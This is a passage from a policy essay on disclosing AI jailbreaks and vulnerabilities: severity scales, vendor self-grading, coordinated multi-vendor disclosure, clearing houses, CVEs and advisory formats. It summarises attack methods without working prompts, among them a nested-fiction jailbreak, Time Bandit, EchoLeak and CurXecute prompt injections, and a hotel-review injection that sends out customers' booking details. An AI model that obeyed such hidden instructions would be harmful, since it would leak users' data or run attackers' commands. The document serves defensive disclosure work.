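None of these scales gives a useful rating to the pathogen jailbreak, which may be the most dangerous of the three. Other groups are working on broader scales. Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, raises the severity when a technique works on more models and across more vendors, which would avoid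 the problem with Anthropic's baseline. OWASP, a software security non-profit, is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general.

A vendor can't wait for these rating schemes to converge. It could use CVSS or Microsoft's levels for anything that breaches a security property, and publish a short scale of its own for safeguard bypasses. Separate ratings are better because the same number on a shared scale would mean different things for the two kinds of problem.

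### Should vendors grade reports about their own products?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often with criteria that finders can't see. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to play down a jailbreak that succeeded. One developer may give its top rating to a finding that hardly interests another. Piao and colleagues note from earlier research that people who report ordinary flaws have also long complained about disputes over severity.

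In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially "narrow" and "non-universal", while the US government stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the severity was still unresolved when the model went offline. An independent rating might have settled the matter sooner, but it might equally have supported Anthropic, since several weaker models could do the same thing.

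The best argument for letting vendors rate their own flaws is that they know their systems best. They have the logs, can run an attack hundreds of times, and can see which data and tools it reached. They don't always rate themselves leniently either. Microsoft scored a flaw in its own Copilot at 9.3 out of 10. But the harm from a Copilot flaw that leaks email is hard to dispute. Rating capability gain takes much more judgement, and in Anthropic's draft a zero on that axis ends the scoring. The rule that raters may only raise the level afterwards doesn't help if the developer chose the zero.

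Publishing the criteria would help with this, because a biologist or security expert could then check a rating against them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. That seems proportionate, because most reports don't need an outside opinion, and a vendor that knows a finder may appeal has a reason to explain its first rating properly.

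Resilient Cyber raises the same worry about the scale, which the companies under assessment are drafting. It would prefer that a body such as OWASP own the scale. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the OWASP project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the argument against companies drafting their own scale still holds. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal has the same problem because the Forum is an industry body.

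### When one jailbreak works on several models

Jailbreaks will probably remain too common for developers to handle each one as an exception. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Good safeguards still make jailbreaks much harder to find. According to CNAS, testers spent more than 1,700 hours on one Anthropic defence without finding a universal jailbreak. But three months later, the UK's AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

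Developers build their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on services from at least half a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one of them, the user asked the model to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it where the model's rules didn't apply. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks minor on their own, but their success on so many services pointed to a shared weakness.

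A finder with such a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, and in what order. This one seems reasonable:

1. On the same day, tell every developer whose model the finder has successfully tested. If one hears earlier and changes its product, observers may work out the technique while the others are still exposed.
2. If there are more than two or three developers, or one doesn't answer, bring in a coordinator. It can also ask developers of similar models to test them.
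3. If the technique could help someone cause mass harm, tell a responsible government body at the same time as the developers.
4. Tell cloud providers and operators when there is a filter or setting that they can apply.
5. Tell the public on a date that everyone has agreed, without a working prompt if it is still dangerous.

Developers tell operators late because a leak becomes more likely as more people learn the method. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with five recipients (1 − 0.98^5) and about 64% with fifty. The 2% is only illustrative, but the effect is large at any plausible figure. The delay also prevents operators from switching off risky tools connected to the model. The developer should therefore tell the travel company early if it knows that the company's product is especially exposed. Larch AI can say "disable outgoing email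 until Friday" without explaining why.

All recipients should agree to the same publication date, share the method only with staff who need it, and generate no more harmful output than is necessary to confirm the problem. If the details leak, the embargo ends for everyone. A developer that finishes its fix early may deploy it, but shouldn't describe the technique before the publication date. Non-disclosure terms in a bounty can prevent this coordination, so finders should check them before submitting a jailbreak that may affect other companies.

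### CERT/CC, the Frontier Model Forum and a clearing house

CERT/CC is the obvious coordinator for these cases. It has contacts at many vendors and its own system for handling reports, and it publishes whether or not a vendor consents. It can also help finders who can't reach a vendor. The finder of Time Bandit, a ChatGPT jailbreak that confused the model about what year it was, had struggled to reach OpenAI before CERT/CC made contact. CERT/CC published a note on the jailbreak in January 2025.

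These cases show that the ordinary process can work for a jailbreak, including one that affects many vendors. But the sample is small, and the jailbreaks weren't severe. CERT/CC specializes in software, so it would need outside help to judge whether a set of laboratory instructions is accurate. It also has no power to make a developer change a model. FLARE-AI already sends reports to CERT/CC, and these reports may bring in more cases than its staff can handle.

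The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of 28 March 2025 lets member developers exchange details directly, quickly and privately. This suits dangerous techniques, but outside finders can't use it to submit reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Even a yearly count would help, because outsiders can't otherwise tell a rarely used agreement from one that works well. The Forum's mandate also includes sharing information with government, academia and civil society, so publishing a count would fit its aims.

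Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up a third-party clearing house for jailbreaks. It would do four things:

- accept reports all year from finders whose identity it has checked
- grade them on a common scale, with specialists to check dangerous outputs
- notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo, and help developers share fixes
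- support finders in publishing afterwards, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish statistics on severity and time to fix for each model

This would let a finder send one report instead of six. Developers would no longer decide severity alone, and no single developer could keep a shared weakness secret. The statistics would let outsiders compare how quickly developers fix jailbreaks.

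There are serious arguments against a clearing house. Its store of working jailbreaks for the world's most capable models would be an attractive target, and one break-in would expose them all. Identity checks would exclude finders who want to stay anonymous. An extra organisation could delay an urgent report that a developer might have dealt with in an hour. The clearing house would also depend on developers for money and access to their models, so its independence would need protection. The phrase "relevant government entities" is hard to interpret when the developers are in the United States, China and France. After Fable 5, a developer may also fear that notifying a government will get its product taken offline.

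CNAS proposes a government process instead. CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, assess its severity and authorise disclosure. Unlike a private body, they could assess classified threats. But a finder may hesitate to hand a hacking technique to the NSA, which also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign systems. Requiring authorisation would also give the government a veto over publication, which finders don't face when they work with CERT/CC.

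A smaller clearing house would avoid the worst of these problems. CERT/CC or a similar coordinator could take the reports and contact developers, while a panel of specialists graded only the cases that might involve mass harm. The coordinator would keep a description, the dates and the result of each case, and delete the working prompt once developers had it. Finders could still report directly to a developer, with a copy to the coordinator. Developers would lose the shared collection of attacks for training filters, but they could exchange attacks among themselves.

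### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

When several companies are working on the same flaw, they need one name for it, which a CVE number provides. Security tools, advisories and patches can all refer to that number, so a hospital can tell that warnings from two suppliers concern the same problem.

AI flaws have received CVE numbers when they breached the security of an identifiable product. An early one was CVE-2019-20634, for a weakness in Proofpoint's email filter. The filter put its scores into message headers, so researchers could collect them, build a copy of the model behind it and learn what kind of email would get through. Two more recent advisories both concern prompt injection:

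| | CVE-2025-32711, "EchoLeak" | CVE-2025-54135, "CurXecute" |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot, a hosted assistant | Cursor, a code editor that programmers install |
| Published | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Finder | Aim Security | Aim Security |
| Attack | An email with hidden instructions made Copilot leak internal data when the victim later asked it a question | Hidden instructions in outside content made the agent create a settings file that ran the attacker's commands |
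| Remedy | Microsoft changed its own servers | Cursor released a new version |
| What users had to do | Nothing | Update to version 1.3.9 or later |

A few years earlier, EchoLeak might not have received a CVE number, because vendors mostly reserved them for flaws in software that customers had to update and fixed online services without assigning one. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would also assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services, even if customers had nothing to install. Other AI vendors with hosted products could do the same.

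Jailbreaks rarely qualify for a CVE identifier, because most fall outside the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability. CERT/CC's note numbers offer an alternative, since they can identify a jailbreak that doesn't meet that definition. Model weights are a borderline case. A hidden behaviour that an attacker planted in a downloadable model seems to qualify, because it breaches the integrity of a product that people install. A model that just refuses too few requests probably doesn't qualify.

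### Advisories for hosted models and for downloaded weights

Most of the sixteen advisory elements in ISO/IEC 29147 work for AI systems, but vendors have to fill them in differently depending on who runs the model.

| Element | Assistant on the vendor's servers | Weights that others have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Affected products | The dates when the flaw was present, because users rarely see a version number | File names, versions and checksums, with a warning that retrained or compressed copies may have the flaw too |
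| Intended audience | Customers whose data or accounts it could reach | Everyone who runs, adapts or hosts the model |
| Impact | What an attacker could do, and what the logs show actually happened | What an attacker could do with typical tools connected; the developer has no logs |
| Remediation | The vendor's change, and anything customers should check | The new file, how to verify it, and a filter for people who can't switch yet |
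| Revision history | A new entry if a rephrased attack gets through | The same, plus each corrected release |

An operator that retrained Larch AI's model on its own data has to repeat that training on the corrected weights and test the result, which may take weeks. Larch AI should say whether this is necessary or whether a filter gives enough protection. The notice should also be on the download page and in the model's documentation, because Larch AI may not know who has a copy. Authenticity matters more here than for a hosted service, because an attacker could offer a poisoned file as the corrected one. Users need a digital signature or a checksum from Larch AI's own website to verify the file.

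For a hosted assistant, an advisory can be very short. The travel company might publish this:

> From 3 September to 2 October 2026, someone could hide instructions in a hotel review that made our booking assistant email a customer's booking details to a stranger. We switched off the assistant's email feature on 2 October. The assistant now sends an email only after you press a button. You do not need to install anything. Our logs show that this happened to 41 customers, and we have written to all of them. If you asked the assistant about a hotel during that time, any message that quotes your booking and asks for money may be a scam. We rate this problem critical. We thank the finder, who prefers to remain anonymous.

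The company could have repaired the assistant without telling anyone, and there are defensible reasons to do so. Customers have nothing to install, a notice may prompt people to look for a variation of the attack that still works, and a developer that adjusts its filters daily could make important warnings harder to notice by announcing each change.

But without a published advisory, the 41 customers would not know why a convincing fraudster had their booking details. Other companies whose assistants read hotel reviews would not check for the same weakness. Operators that had added their own protection could not tell whether it was safe to remove, and if a later model reintroduced the flaw, they would have no public record to test against. The finder would have no public evidence of the work. Not publishing also makes statistics unreliable, as it does for Anthropic's count of patched open-source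 flaws.

A vendor can set a threshold for individual advisories to avoid publishing too many or none. It could publish one when a flaw let someone reach another person's data or act on that person's behalf, or when operators or people with downloaded copies need to take action. It could report safeguard bypasses in a monthly notice that gives the number confirmed, their severity, the models affected and the time each fix took, without describing the methods.
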